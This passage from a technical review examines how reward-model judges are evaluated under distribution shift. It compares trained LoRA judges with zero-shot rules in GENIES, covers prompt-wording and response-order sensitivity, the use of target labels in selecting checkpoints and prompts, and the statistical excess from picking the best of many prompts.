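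This means the zero-shot rule and the LoRA judge aren't independent attempts at the task. When both do badly on a target, the small gap between them is weak evidence of whether the source labels contained something useful, and the size of $S$ relative to chance is better evidence.

### How well the researchers trained the judges

A fair test of transfer needs the best judge that the source data allow, and the LoRA judges probably fell short of that. They were trained for 100 steps of 32 examples, which is nearly five passes through the source data of about 650 examples. Developers of reward models often make only one pass. The judges usually converged within 50 steps and then began to overfit.

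The researchers saved a checkpoint every 25 steps and kept the one with the lowest evaluation loss. They had four to choose from, and even the earliest had already been trained on the whole dataset once. They don't specify which data they used to compute that loss. The paper's rules limit each method to source data, so they presumably used a held-out part of the source. That avoids oracle selection, but the chosen checkpoint may not be the best one for the target.

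For the LLaMA models, the researchers copied LoRA's learning rates from the paper that introduced the four-bit version of the method. They searched for a LoRA learning rate only on a smaller model, OpenLLaMA-3B. They did run a search for prompt-tuning on the larger models, and it still came last, so a search doesn't guarantee a good result. But a copied learning rate can at best match the optimal one, and any shortfall favours the zero-shot rule in this comparison.

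Four-bit quantization, which stores each weight in four bits to save memory, probably also reduced accuracy. Clymer and colleagues estimated the loss at around 5%. They applied it to every method, so it should have weakened the zero-shot rule too, and there's no clear reason to expect that one judge lost more accuracy than the other.

The benchmark's rules hold the trained judges back in another way. A method may look at only one target example at a time and can't cluster the target data. The rules also restrict adding or generating source data. Clymer and colleagues had good reasons for this, since extra data could erase the shift they wanted to study, but a developer building a real judge would have no such restriction.

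Comparing LoRA with the Mass Mean Shift probe suggests how much the choice of method matters. With the same backbone and source labels, the probe scored 12% on the benchmark and LoRA scored 4%, so the source data contained more transferable information than LoRA learned. But a developer couldn't have known to choose the probe. Going by held-out source accuracy, they would probably have picked LoRA, which scored 94% against the probe's 86% when each was trained and tested on the same kind of data. Quoting the 12% as what training can achieve therefore means choosing the method by its target scores.

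### Six target examples in 650

In a separate experiment, Clymer and colleagues mixed target examples into the source data, at 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% or 35% of the total, before training LLaMA-30B with LoRA. They report that 1%, about six of the 650 training examples, was enough to change the result completely for most of the shifts. On sycophancy_mimicry, accuracy rose sharply after the judge trained on only a few target examples.

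The paper is inconsistent about alpaca_long, the target where longer responses are better. It gives alpaca_long as an example of this sensitivity, then describes the shift from alpaca_short to alpaca_long as the exception. In that shift, the judge still preferred short responses even when 10% of its training data contradicted that preference. The training loss fell almost to zero anyway, and the researchers think the model may have memorised the contradictory examples while keeping its preference.

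Six examples are too few to teach a model much, so where they were enough, the model must already have been able to judge the target. The source data probably fitted several rules equally well, such as "prefer the response that follows the instruction" and "prefer the agreeable one", and the extra examples ruled out the wrong ones.

This also makes these scores fragile as evidence about training. If a few target-like items slipped into a source dataset, the trained judge could go from losing badly to winning easily, and the paper would report good transfer. The scores in GENIES are also too pessimistic for a developer who can confidently label even a few target examples, because the trained judges in GENIES get none.

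### The choice of shifts

Clymer and colleagues chose the 15 benchmark shifts partly because standard fine-tuning did badly on them. That makes sense for a benchmark meant to drive progress, since LLaMA-30B already came close to its ceiling on many of the other shifts. But it also means the benchmark average understates how well LoRA does on distribution shifts in general.

The size of the effect can be estimated from the table of averages. The columns for extreme and probing shifts must cover more than the 15 shifts in the benchmark, because LoRA scores 7% and 9% in them but averages only 4% on the benchmark. If the researchers had drawn nine extreme and six probing shifts at random from the full set, LoRA's expected lead would have been about 8%, twice its actual lead. Mass Mean Shift's expected lead would have been about 10%, and its actual lead was 12%. On the full set, Mass Mean Shift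 ties with LoRA on extreme shifts and beats it by five points on probing shifts, but on the benchmark it beats LoRA by eight points.

This choice also lowered the zero-shot rule's accuracy, because the rule fails on the same targets as LoRA. By the same calculation, and treating $T$ as one, its expected accuracy falls from roughly 61% to 51%, while LoRA's falls from 69% to 55%. Some of LoRA's larger drop is real, since these shifts are hard for it. The rest is probably bad luck, because a shift was more likely to enter the benchmark if LoRA had an unlucky training run on it, and the same unlucky score then counted in the benchmark average.

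Readers who look through the 15 results and single out those where nothing beats zero-shot are making a further selection. If the six judges (the zero-shot rule and the five methods in the breakdown) were equally good on every target and their scores differed only by independent noise, each would come top on one target in six on average, so the zero-shot rule would beat all five others on two or three of the 15. The actual breakdown has two such targets, counting the one with ties.

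The programming and puzzle results may well be real, since on many targets the methods differ by far more than noise. But finding two such results among 15 shifts isn't evidence of anything by itself. Picking them out also exaggerates the gap, because a shift is more likely to be picked if the zero-shot rule was lucky there or the trained judges were unlucky. A paired test on each shift, corrected for the 15 comparisons, would show which leads are larger than sampling error. Testing the same judges on new programming problems would be even better.

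### Newer models

GENIES tested one family of 2023 models on data that ChatGPT partly wrote. Its results hint at how model size matters. Across four models from 3 to 30 billion parameters, the trained LoRA judge and the zero-shot rule both became more accurate on extreme shifts as size increased, but LoRA improved faster and widened its lead. On probing shifts, larger models generalised no better on average. The ranking of shifts from easy to hard was also fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.95 between LoRA's accuracies on the 13-billion-parameter model and on the largest. These models differ in size by a factor of only about ten, which is a narrow range for extrapolating to current systems.

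No one seems to have published a rerun with a backbone from 2025 or 2026. An October 2025 survey by Liu and colleagues concludes that existing reward models still generalise poorly. One study it covers found that judges trained with DPO, which derives a reward score from a language model's own token probabilities, lost up to 7% in accuracy when a different model wrote the responses, and did worse than ordinary reward models. But these results don't show how accurate an untrained judge with the same backbone would have been on the same responses.

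## How prompt wording and answer format change a zero-shot judge's accuracy

The zero-shot baseline in GENIES never asks the model which response is better. Most zero-shot judges do get a question, which a researcher has to write, so the accuracy in the results table belongs to a model together with a prompt. The researcher makes at least six choices:

- **Wording.** "Which response is better?" and "Which response is of higher quality?" ask for the same thing.
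- **Criteria.** The prompt can leave "better" undefined or include a rubric, a list of qualities such as accuracy and clarity.
- **One response or two.** The judge can compare the responses directly or score each separately. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) calls these pairwise comparison and direct assessment.
- **Order.** In a direct comparison, one response has to come first.
- **Reasoning.** The judge can answer at once or write out an analysis.
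- **Reading the verdict.** The researcher can use token probabilities or the written text.

These choices interact. Reasoning made the Llama judge that Wang and colleagues tested less accurate when the judge scored responses separately, but more accurate when it compared them.

### Accuracy under fifteen protocols

Liu, Shi and colleagues (*REIFE*, 2025) directly measured how prompting affects accuracy, using 1,030 human-labelled pairs from four datasets. They gave 38 models one short prompt asking which output is better. They then tested 25 of these models, all open-weight, with 15 protocols, each made up of one or more prompts. The judges saw every pair in both orders, and the accuracies below are averages over the two orders.

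The short prompt averaged 66.2% across the 25 models. The best protocol, at 67.9%, had the judge analyse each response separately before comparing them. The worst, at 60.8%, had the judge assess several aspects of quality in a single pass. The protocol that asked for reasoning before the verdict scored 65.6%, slightly below the short prompt.

Averaging over models and datasets hides larger effects. The protocol that assesses each aspect in a separate call scored highest of the 15 on MTBench, a set of multi-turn conversations, with 72.5% against 70.7% for the short prompt. On LLMBar-Adversarial, a much harder set, it scored 42.3%, while the short prompt scored 53.5%.

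Liu and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with the short prompt and with the prompts from three popular benchmarks. They scored several trained judges on the same pairs. One of these, the reward model OffsetBias, is in the last row:

| Judge | LLMBar-Natural | LLMBar-Adversarial | MTBench | InstruSum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, short prompt | 97.5% | 84.5% | 79.8% | 81.3% | 85.7% |
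| GPT-4o, ArenaHard prompt | 94.5% | 78.8% | 83.2% | 75.4% | 83.0% |
| GPT-4o, WildBench prompt | 95.5% | 75.5% | 84.0% | 73.7% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4o, AlpacaEval prompt | 94.0% | 70.2% | 83.7% | 76.5% | 81.1% |
| OffsetBias, trained | 93.0% | 77.1% | 81.0% | 74.0% | 81.3% |

On average, GPT-4o beats the trained judge by 4.4 points with the short prompt and trails it by 0.2 with the AlpacaEval prompt. On LLMBar-Adversarial, GPT-4o ranges from 7.4 points ahead to 6.9 points behind, depending on the prompt. But on MTBench, the short prompt is the only one of the four with which GPT-4o loses to OffsetBias. MTBench has only 200 pairs, so differences of four points could be chance.

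Prompt choice matters less for ranking zero-shot models against each other. Across the 25 open models, accuracy with the short prompt had a rank correlation of 0.98 with average accuracy over all 15 protocols. But these models' accuracies range from about 50% to 84%, so a shift of a few points rarely changes their order. The gap between a trained judge and a good zero-shot one is usually much smaller.

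Some of the protocols change more than the prompt. One, which averages 67.7%, shows the judge a reference answer written by GPT-4o, so a small model's score partly reflects GPT-4o's knowledge. Each protocol also has only one wording, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that testing several would give more stable results.

### Changed verdicts and changed accuracy

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested the effect of prompt wording on 25 judges. It used 880 items from existing human-labelled collections, each with two instructions that differed only in wording. Depending on the item, the judge had to decide whether a statement was true (250 items), rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 (250), pick the more relevant of two passages (250) or pick the response people had preferred (130).

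A judge can change its verdict even when the prompt stays the same, so the researchers sent each prompt twice. They subtracted the judge's agreement with itself on identical prompts from its agreement across the two wordings. A judge that often disagrees with itself on identical prompts will look misleadingly stable on this measure, so they excluded cases with self-agreement below 90%.

Bellibatlu and colleagues found that rewording the prompt lowered agreement by 18.1 points on coherence, 5.7 on truth, 4.5 on preference and 3.4 on relevance. After accounting for the weaknesses that models from one company often share, they could show that the drop exceeded two points, their threshold for practical importance, only on coherence and truth. Much of the coherence drop comes from the five-point scale, which gives a verdict more ways to change. When they collapsed the ratings to high and low,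 the drop shrank to 7.4 points.

These are changes in verdicts, which need not change accuracy. Suppose a judge compares 1,000 pairs under two wordings and its verdict changes on 45. With $a$ for the share of pairs that go from right to wrong and $b$ for the share that go from wrong to right,

$$\text{verdicts changed} = a + b, \qquad \text{accuracy lost} = a - b$$

If 30 of 1,000 verdicts go from right to wrong and 15 go from wrong to right, accuracy falls by 1.5 points. If the 45 changes split almost evenly, accuracy barely moves, and if they all go one way, it moves by 4.5 points. The share of changed verdicts is therefore an upper limit on the change in accuracy.

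On the preference task, Llama 3.3 70B gave the same verdict under both wordings 96.5% of the time, so its accuracy can differ by at most 3.5 points between two wordings, on average. Llama 4 Scout gave the same verdict 84.6% of the time, so its limit is 15.4 points. The true effects are probably well below these limits, since some verdicts will change from wrong to right and others from right to wrong, but the paper doesn't report accuracy for each wording. The design can't show which wording is best, because each item appears under only two of the five wordings for its task.

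Yagubyan found an apparently larger effect in a much smaller test. He gave two OpenAI judges ten questions under two prompts and collected 20 verdicts for each combination of judge, question and prompt. Changing the prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of the 20 cases. If the cases are treated as independent, the 95% interval is about 11% to 47%, but it should be wider because both judges answered the same ten questions. The second prompt also added step-by-step instructions, so more than the wording changed. The response pairs were closely matched, so some majorities would probably have changed even if he had repeated the first prompt. He had no human labels, so the test doesn't measure accuracy.

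Bellibatlu and colleagues also cite *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, a 2025 study by Li and colleagues, as finding that a judge's reliability depends heavily on its prompt template. That study mainly examines attacks on judges, so its result may not apply to accuracy on ordinary pairs.

### The order of the responses

The order of the responses can distort accuracy far more than prompt wording if the test set always puts the better response in the same place. Suppose a judge decides 70% of pairs on the quality of the responses, gets 80% of those right, and picks whichever response comes first on the other 30%. The pairs decided on quality contribute 56 points, so the judge scores 86% if the better response always comes first and 56% if it always comes second. Testing both orders and averaging gives 71%, the score expected if the judge picked at random on the other 30%.

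In an earlier version of *JudgeSense*, the correct answer came first in every pairwise item, so a judge that always answered "A" would have scored perfectly. The researchers withdrew that version and rebuilt the benchmark with every pair in both orders.

A judge that ignores order will pick the first response exactly half the time when it sees every pair both ways. In the rebuilt benchmark, the median judge picked it 50.4% of the time on preference and 51.8% on relevance. The highest rate for any judge was 60%, which requires picking the first response in both orders on at least about 20% of pairs. Order effects therefore look small for a typical judge and substantial for a few, although a judge could also score near 50% by favouring the first response on some pairs and the second on others.

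Yagubyan found a stronger lean toward the first response in one of his two judges, GPT-4o-mini, whose majority verdict favored it on 21 of 29 tasks. GPT-4.1-mini's did so on 17, which is within chance. He notes that GPT-4o-mini had written one of the two responses in every pair, so a preference for its own work could explain part of the result. His pairs were also closely matched, and Bellibatlu and colleagues report that a study by Shi and colleagues, covering twelve judges and more than 100,000 evaluations, found order effects to be strongest when the responses are close in quality.

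Some researchers count a pair as correct only if the judge is right in both orders. The imaginary judge would then score 56%, and a judge that guessed independently each time would score 25%. This rule would be unfair in a comparison with a scalar reward model, which scores each response separately. Order can't affect its scores, so it would still get 50% by guessing. Averaging accuracy over the two orders keeps the guessing rate at 50% for both judges.

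A judge can also use both orders to reach a single verdict. In one REIFE protocol, the model sees its own conflicting verdicts and has to resolve them. This protocol averaged 66.8%, compared with 65.6% for the same kind of reasoning in a single order. The gain is modest, and the protocol is a different judge that requires more compute.

### Is prompt sensitivity an artefact?

Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a much larger prompt effect from the wider literature. In a 2024 study by Sclar and colleagues, formatting alone changed a model's accuracy by as much as 76 points on some benchmarks. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of this sensitivity comes from how researchers score the answers. A rigid scoring program will mark a right answer wrong if it comes in an unexpected form.

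One study tested seven models on six question-answering benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates when its answer was taken to be the option it gave the highest probability. The standard deviation was 28 percentage points, but it fell to half a point when a Gemini model instead checked Gemma's written answers against the answer key. The ranking of the four open models also became more stable, with the average rank correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, a careful scoring program that could recognise equivalent expressions worked about as well as the Gemini model.

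Individual answers can change between templates even when average accuracy is steady. Human annotators graded Gemma's answers to 50 questions from GPQA Diamond, a hard science test, under all 12 templates. On 48% of the questions, Gemma was right under some templates and wrong under others. Hua and colleagues still report a low standard deviation for average accuracy on this benchmark as well.

None of this covers pairwise judging. The Gemini judge had a correct answer to compare with, which is much easier than deciding which of two essays is better. Hua and colleagues varied the prompts of the models answering the questions but kept the judge's prompt the same within each benchmark. They also tried a second model as the judge on ARC-Challenge, with nearly identical results, but that tests the choice of judge, not the wording of its prompt. Bellibatlu and colleagues also point out that stability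 in the models being judged doesn't show how stable the judge is.

Part of the objection applies to judges, because choosing between A and B is a two-option multiple-choice question. Villuri and colleagues found that reading the first token's probabilities can force a verdict from a judge that was about to write something else. Scoring programs can also fail to read written verdicts. On the relevance task in *JudgeSense*, the program couldn't read 32.7% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's outputs under one set of wordings and 12.2% under the other.

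Bellibatlu and colleagues say that their small, fixed answer sets protect their results from this criticism. That seems too strong, because they count an unreadable output as a disagreement, so a wording that produces more unreadable outputs will make the judge look less stable. They do say that the Sonnet result is not evidence about wording. But unreadable outputs can't explain all of the changes in verdict. When Llama 3.1 8B judged whether statements were true, every output was readable, and repeated runs of identical prompts agreed 99.8% of the time. Its verdict still changed on 11.6% of statements when the wording changed.

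### Templates and settings for trained judges

The accuracy of trained judges also depends on prompts and settings. In GENIES, a different prompt more than halved the LAT probe's lead over the zero-shot rule. A scalar reward model doesn't need a question, but its input still needs a chat template, the markup that separates the user's request from the response.

Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* investigates a user's observation that reward models' accuracy changed with batch size. Batch size is the number of texts processed at once, and it shouldn't affect accuracy. On 985 pairs, one well-built reward model scored 76.4% with a batch size of 1, 77.1% with 5 and 77.6% with 20. A weaker one rose from 43.1% to 47.7% when the batch size went from 1 to 5.

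Most of the weaker model's change came from how the software cut and padded texts. It sometimes cut off a long response's last token, which a scalar judge needs for its score. After the maintainers changed the cutting and padding, the same two batch sizes gave 46.6% and 46.7%. Interconnects concludes that an error of 1 to 3% is unavoidable on most results.

The evidence on chat templates is more limited. With a batch size of 1, the weaker model scored 45.2% with the correct template and 46.6% with the wrong one. The difference shrank to 0.4 points at a batch size of 20. Both scores at a batch size of 1 are below chance, so the test shows little about how much a wrong template would hurt a good reward model.

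Settings also affect how consistent zero-shot judges are. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent program that sent it items in batches of fifty and didn't let them control the temperature. On identical coherence prompts, its agreement with itself fell from 99.8% to 68.4%. In Yagubyan's tests, setting the temperature to zero reduced the share of verdicts that differed from the majority. That share fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for one judge, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for the other.

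A comparison should run each trained judge with the template from its training and check that the software isn't cutting off responses. Trying many prompts makes less sense for a trained generative judge, because these judges are usually built for a fixed format. But if a researcher tunes the zero-shot prompt for days and runs the trained judge once with default settings, some of the zero-shot judge's advantage may come from the extra tuning.

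### Reporting a spread over prompts

Testing a zero-shot judge with only one prompt can understate its accuracy, and reporting its best result from many prompts can overstate the accuracy a developer could expect. For example, Llama 3.1 8B scored 50.9% on LLMBar-Adversarial with REIFE's short prompt, 54.7% on average over the 15 protocols and 69.4% with the best of them. A trained judge that scored 60% would beat the first two results by more than 5 points but fall more than 9 points short of the third.

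Liu and colleagues report that choosing the best protocol for each model on each dataset improves on the short prompt by about 5.5 points on average across the 25 models. The gain tends to be larger for weaker models, at 9.4 points for Mistral 7B and 3.2 for Llama 3.1 405B. Some of the gain is luck, because they used the test labels to choose the best protocols. The best single protocol for all models and datasets added only 1.7 points, and it was also chosen using the test labels.

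A fairer method is to fix a set of reasonable prompts before looking at any target labels, run each prompt with the answers in both orders, and report every result, along with the average and range of the zero-shot advantage. If we treat the four GPT-4o prompts as such a set, GPT-4o leads OffsetBias by 1.7 points on average, with a range from −0.2 to 4.4. On LLMBar-Adversarial, the average lead is 0.2 points and the range is −6.9 to 7.4, so reporting either end alone would be misleading.

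*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) reports results this way when comparing two training methods. It gives the new method's win rate over the old one under three prompts and two judges. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the win rates on one dataset were 51.8%, 54.6% and 50.1%. Reporting all three shows that the new method wins each time but almost ties under one prompt. These are win rates rather than accuracies because there were no correct verdicts to check against.

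The range across prompts tends to widen as the researcher adds prompts, and it leaves out the sampling error from the test pairs, so it isn't a confidence interval. That sampling error has to be calculated separately. The average also depends on which prompts are in the set. AlpacaEval's prompt averaged 59.4% across the 25 open models, almost seven points below the short prompt, so including it would lower those judges' average. A researcher can drop prompts that produce many unreadable verdicts without using any labels, but dropping a prompt for low accuracy would mean using the labels to choose prompts again.

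A developer who must commit to one judge can also take a vote across prompts, which needs no target labels. In REIFE, a majority vote over five protocols averaged 67.3%, which is 1.1 points above the short prompt and 0.6 below the best single protocol, but the vote takes several times as much compute.

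## Choosing checkpoints, hyperparameters and prompts without target labels

A vote across prompts needs no labels, but choosing between prompts usually does, and a trained judge involves many more choices than a prompt. The researcher has to choose a backbone, a learning rate, a number of training steps, a checkpoint and, for a probe, the layers to read. The comparison assumes that nobody has labels for the target, so the researcher cannot try several options and keep whichever scores best on it.

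The usual substitute for target accuracy is accuracy on held-out source data, which can rank judges in the wrong order. Suppose the longer response is better in 85% of source pairs but only 10% of target pairs. One checkpoint always picks the longer response, while another checks the reasoning and gets 75% right on both source and target. Source accuracy favours the length checkpoint, which scores 85% on the source but only 10% on the target. Collecting more source data wouldn't help, because the longer response is usually better in source pairs. A milder reversal occurred in GENIES, where LoRA beat the Mass Mean Shift probe on held-out source data but lost to it on the benchmark.

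### Three selection rules from image recognition

Researchers in image recognition faced this problem before researchers on reward judges did. They would train a classifier on photographs and cartoons, say, and test it on sketches. By 2020 they had published more than thirty methods for this, often without explaining how they chose the settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, reran eight of these methods alongside plain training, which just minimises the average error on the source data. Their test suite, DomainBed, applies three selection rules:

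- Source validation holds back a fifth of the data from each source, pools it, and keeps the model with the highest accuracy there. It assumes that the target resembles the sources.
- Leave-one-source-out trains once for each source, leaving that source out and testing on it. The researcher keeps the settings with the best average and retrains on everything. It assumes that the target differs from the sources in roughly the way they differ from one another.
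- The oracle picks the settings that do best on labelled target data. DomainBed limits it to 20 settings and to the final checkpoint of each run, because with unlimited access a researcher could simply train on the target.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random settings for each method and target on seven datasets and repeated the study three times, for a total of 45,900 training runs. The table gives average accuracy over the seven datasets and results for one of them, Colored MNIST, which contains handwritten digits in colours that predict the label well in some domains and are misleading in another. IRM (Invariant Risk Minimization) is a method for finding features that work equally well in every source.

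| Selection rule | Plain training, average | Best rival, average | Plain training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source validation | 67.0% | 67.2% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave-one-source-out | 63.8% | 64.7% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Oracle | 68.9% | 69.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

Under any one rule, no method beat plain training by as much as a point on average. Plain training also beat the best earlier published results on four datasets, by 0.8 to 2.0 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say this doesn't refute the earlier papers. They gave plain training a larger network, more varied training images and a proper search over settings, and some of the rival methods might improve with the same changes. But much of the apparent progress probably came from comparing new methods with a weak baseline.

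Mixing the selection rules would have produced a misleading advantage for IRM. IRM averages 69.2% with the oracle and 66.0% with source validation. A paper that used the oracle for IRM and source validation for plain training would report a lead of 2.2 points. IRM trails by 1.0 point when both methods use source validation and leads by 0.3 when both use the oracle.

The oracle improves plain training by about two points. DomainBed chose the settings on one fifth of the target data and scored them on the rest, so this gain reflects information about the target that a developer wouldn't have, rather than luck on the test items. Much of the gain comes from Colored MNIST. Without that dataset, the oracle adds 1.2 points to plain training, and leave-one-source-out lowers the score by 0.8 points instead of 3.2.

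Leave-one-source-out's poor results in DomainBed are a little surprising, because it seems closer to testing on an unfamiliar target than ordinary held-out validation is. A developer with labelled chat, coding and mathematics data could still try it on a judge by training on two of the three and validating on the third. But DomainBed's results suggest that it may not lead to better choices than ordinary held-out data.

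These results come from image classifiers in 2020, and the gaps may differ in size for reward judges. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that whoever proposes a training method also specify how to choose its settings, and this applies to reward judges too. A claim that "training does not transfer" is then a claim about both the method and its selection rule.

### Is source validation too harsh?

*WOODS* (Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) is a similar test suite for data that unfold over time, such as brain recordings and videos. Three of its datasets are artificial and work like the length example. A misleading feature predicts the label about 85% of the time in the source and 10% in the target, while a reliable feature predicts it 75% of the time in both.

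With source validation, all nine methods scored about 10% on these datasets, far below the 50% expected from guessing. With a DomainBed-style oracle, IRM scored 54.1% and a related method, VREx, scored 54.7%, while plain training scored 23.7%. The gap of about 30 points between plain training and the other two methods therefore didn't show up under source validation.

Whether that makes the rule too harsh depends on the question it is used to answer. Source validation gives the right result for a developer with no target labels, who would have ended up with a 10% judge whichever method they used. But that result doesn't show that IRM learned nothing useful from the source. Using target labels to choose one of 20 settings adds at most $\log_2 20$, or about 4.3, bits of information about the target, no more than five yes-or-no labels could carry, and nearly everything else in the model came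 from the source data.

The artificial datasets are also extreme by design. On five real datasets, including ones on sleep stages and sign language, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues used a milder oracle. They kept the checkpoint that did best on source validation within each run and used target accuracy only to choose between runs. This added 0.6 to 2.6 points, depending on the method. IRM had succeeded on the artificial data, but here it trailed plain training by 3.8 points with source validation and by 5.1 with the milder oracle.

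Yu and colleagues worry instead that DomainBed's rules are too lenient. A researcher can follow source validation exactly after first limiting the search to settings that worked on the test data. The same problem can arise with reward judges, because people reuse learning rates and prompts from papers that reported results on the same benchmarks.

They propose testing each trained model on several targets at once, with the same settings for all of them. In four groups of image targets, choosing settings for three targets together instead of one reduced the oracle's gain by 35% to 79%. For reward judges, this means using one checkpoint for the whole benchmark instead of choosing a new one for each distribution shift.

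For a study of transfer, the most informative report would give the source-validation result as the main result and the oracle result, clearly labelled, as a sign of what the source data could have supported. If both are poor, bad selection is less likely to be the cause.

### Choosing prompts from a handful of examples

Prompted models have a selection problem too. Many papers claiming that language models could learn a task from a few examples in the prompt had used large labelled sets to choose the prompt's wording. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) examines how well the models do when the researcher has only the few examples.

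They tested nine models, from 82 million to 175 billion parameters, on 41 kinds of factual question, such as where a person was born. Each kind of question had about 12 candidate prompts and five labelled examples. To choose a prompt by cross-validation, they put four of the examples in the prompt, measured the probability the model gave to the right answer for the fifth, and repeated this until each example had been the one left out. A second criterion, minimum description length, measures how well the model predicts each example from those before it.

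Both criteria barely improved on picking a prompt at random. They closed only 20 to 40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best one, and ended up 5 to 7 points below the best. For most model sizes, the prompt chosen by cross-validation beat the average prompt about 56% of the time. It had roughly a 27% chance of lowering accuracy by around 13%. With the largest model, GPT-3, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for random selection.

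Performance also dropped when Perez and colleagues chose training settings without a large labelled set. For ADAPET, then a leading method for learning from a few examples, the drop was 2 to 10% across eight tasks.

These results come from models that predate chat training, and recalling a birthplace isn't much like judging an essay. Recent judges may also depend less on the choice of prompt, since the best single protocol in REIFE beat the short prompt by only 1.7 points. But even five labels from the target, which is more than a zero-shot judge is allowed to use, gave very little guidance.

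### How much luck is in the best of twenty

Picking the best of several prompts on the test set inflates the score even if all the prompts are equally good. If 20 prompts each have a true accuracy of 75% and are tested on the same 200 response pairs, the standard error of each measured score is $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25/200}$, or 3.1 points. Some prompts will score above 75% by chance, and the researcher reports the highest score.

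If the 20 errors were independent and normally distributed, the highest would on average be 1.87 standard errors above zero. The winning prompt would then score about 80.7%, which is 5.7 points too high.

In practice the errors aren't independent, because all the prompts face the same pairs and use the same model. With a correlation of $\rho$ between any two prompts' errors, a share $\rho$ of the variance is common to all of them. As in a paired test, that common part cancels out, and only the remaining share, $1-\rho$, separates the winner from the rest:

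$$\text{expected excess} \approx c_k\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)(1-\rho)}{n}}$$

Here $p$ is the true accuracy, $n$ is the number of pairs and $c_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ normal draws. With a correlation of 0.8, the excess for 20 prompts falls to 2.6 points.

| Prompts tried | Excess, independent errors | Excess, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 points | 1.6 points |
| 10 | 4.7 points | 2.1 points |
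| 20 | 5.7 points | 2.6 points |
| 50 | 6.9 points | 3.1 points |

Most of the harm comes from the first few prompts, and going from 20 prompts to 50 adds only half a point in the right-hand column. Quadrupling the test set from 200 pairs to 800 would halve every figure in the table.

Papers rarely report $\rho$, but the excess can also be estimated from the share of pairs on which two prompts disagree. Two equally accurate judges disagree on a share $d = 2p(1-p)(1-\rho)$ of the pairs, so the excess is about $c_k\sqrt{d/2n}$. A correlation of 0.8 corresponds to disagreement on 7.5% of pairs. In tests by Bellibatlu and colleagues, rewording the prompt changed 3.5% of Llama 3.3 70B's preference verdicts and 15.4% of Llama 4 Scout's. With 20 prompts and 200 pairs, those rates would give excesses of about 1.7 and 3.7 points.

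The formula also applies to trained judges, with settings or checkpoints in place of prompts. The excess may well be larger for them, because separate training runs can disagree more than two wordings of a question do. If 20 runs disagreed with one another on 20% of the pairs, the best run's score would be about 4.2 points too high.

Prompts differ in quality, so the top-scoring prompt usually wins partly because it is better and partly by luck. Scoring it again on fresh pairs removes the luck, but the remaining improvement may still depend on target labels that a developer wouldn't have. Perez and colleagues seem to have picked the best prompt on the same examples they used to score it, so some of the 5-to-7-point gap they found may be luck.

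### Automatic prompt optimisation

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly automated the search for better judge prompts. In a typical loop, the judge scores some labelled examples, a second language model reads the mistakes and rewrites the instructions, and the program keeps the new prompt if it makes the judge agree better with the labels. The judge's weights never change, but calling the result zero-shot can be misleading because the prompt was fitted to labelled examples.

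Tuning prompts with target labels can make a large difference. In *Bi-Level Prompt Optimization for Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Pan, Kan and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for image judges using human labels from the same datasets they tested on. Over at most five rounds of rewriting, one judge's accuracy at telling safe images from unsafe ones rose from 67% to 82%. Accuracy at judging whether images matched their captions rose less, from 75% to 82%.

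The 15-point gain came from target labels, and it is larger than most of the gaps between trained and zero-shot judges in this field. The optimiser fits a prompt to labels much as fine-tuning fits weights to them. Pan and colleagues present their method as a cheaper and more flexible alternative to fine-tuning, but they mainly compare it with three other prompt optimisers, which doesn't show whether a judge fine-tuned on the same images would have done better. As Perez and colleagues stated in 2021, a method that uses labelled examples to choose its prompt should be compared with ordinary supervised training on the same total number of labels, including those used to choose the prompt.

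Prompts fitted to one distribution can also fail on another. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that rate shopping chatbots for bias, toxicity and unwanted personalisation. Each judge worked through a stream of 500 conversation turns while a program retuned its prompt on past human ratings. After turn 214, the researchers abruptly changed the mix of ratings. They compared each tuned prompt with an untuned prompt written from a description of the criteria and run on the same model, so this is close to a same-backbone test of source tuning against zero-shot judging.

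In one type of stream, a GPT-5.4-nano judge whose rubric the program had rewritten made errors 58% smaller than the untuned judge's just before the stream changed, but its errors were 12% larger just after. After the program retuned the prompt on newer ratings, the judge regained a lead, which reached 25% by the end of the stream. Kleinkop and colleagues say the pattern is consistent with specialisation to the earlier data, but don't claim to have shown that overfitting caused it.

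The same streams also test source selection on recent judges. Kleinkop and colleagues ran six tuning methods on each of two models. On both models, choosing the method that improved most on the source, before the change, would have meant choosing the worst of the six immediately after it. But nine of the twelve combinations of method and model beat the untuned prompt just after the change, so tuning on the source usually helped. Each figure is a median over three streams and covers about 50 turns, so the results could be quite noisy.

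Small tuning sets make overfitting easier. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that rates code from 1 to 5. With its tuned prompt, the judge matched the reference score exactly on 80% of a small calibration subset, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54 code directories. The paper gives the size of the subset as 15 directories in one place and 10 cases in another. If the subset was part of the full set, the judge matched 41% of the remaining directories (16 of 39) for a subset of 15, or 45% (20 of 44) for a subset of 10.

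Overfitting may not explain the whole drop. Senior engineers scored 15 of the directories and a model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39, so the difference in labelling could account for some of it. The result of 12 matches out of 15 is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 52% to 96%.

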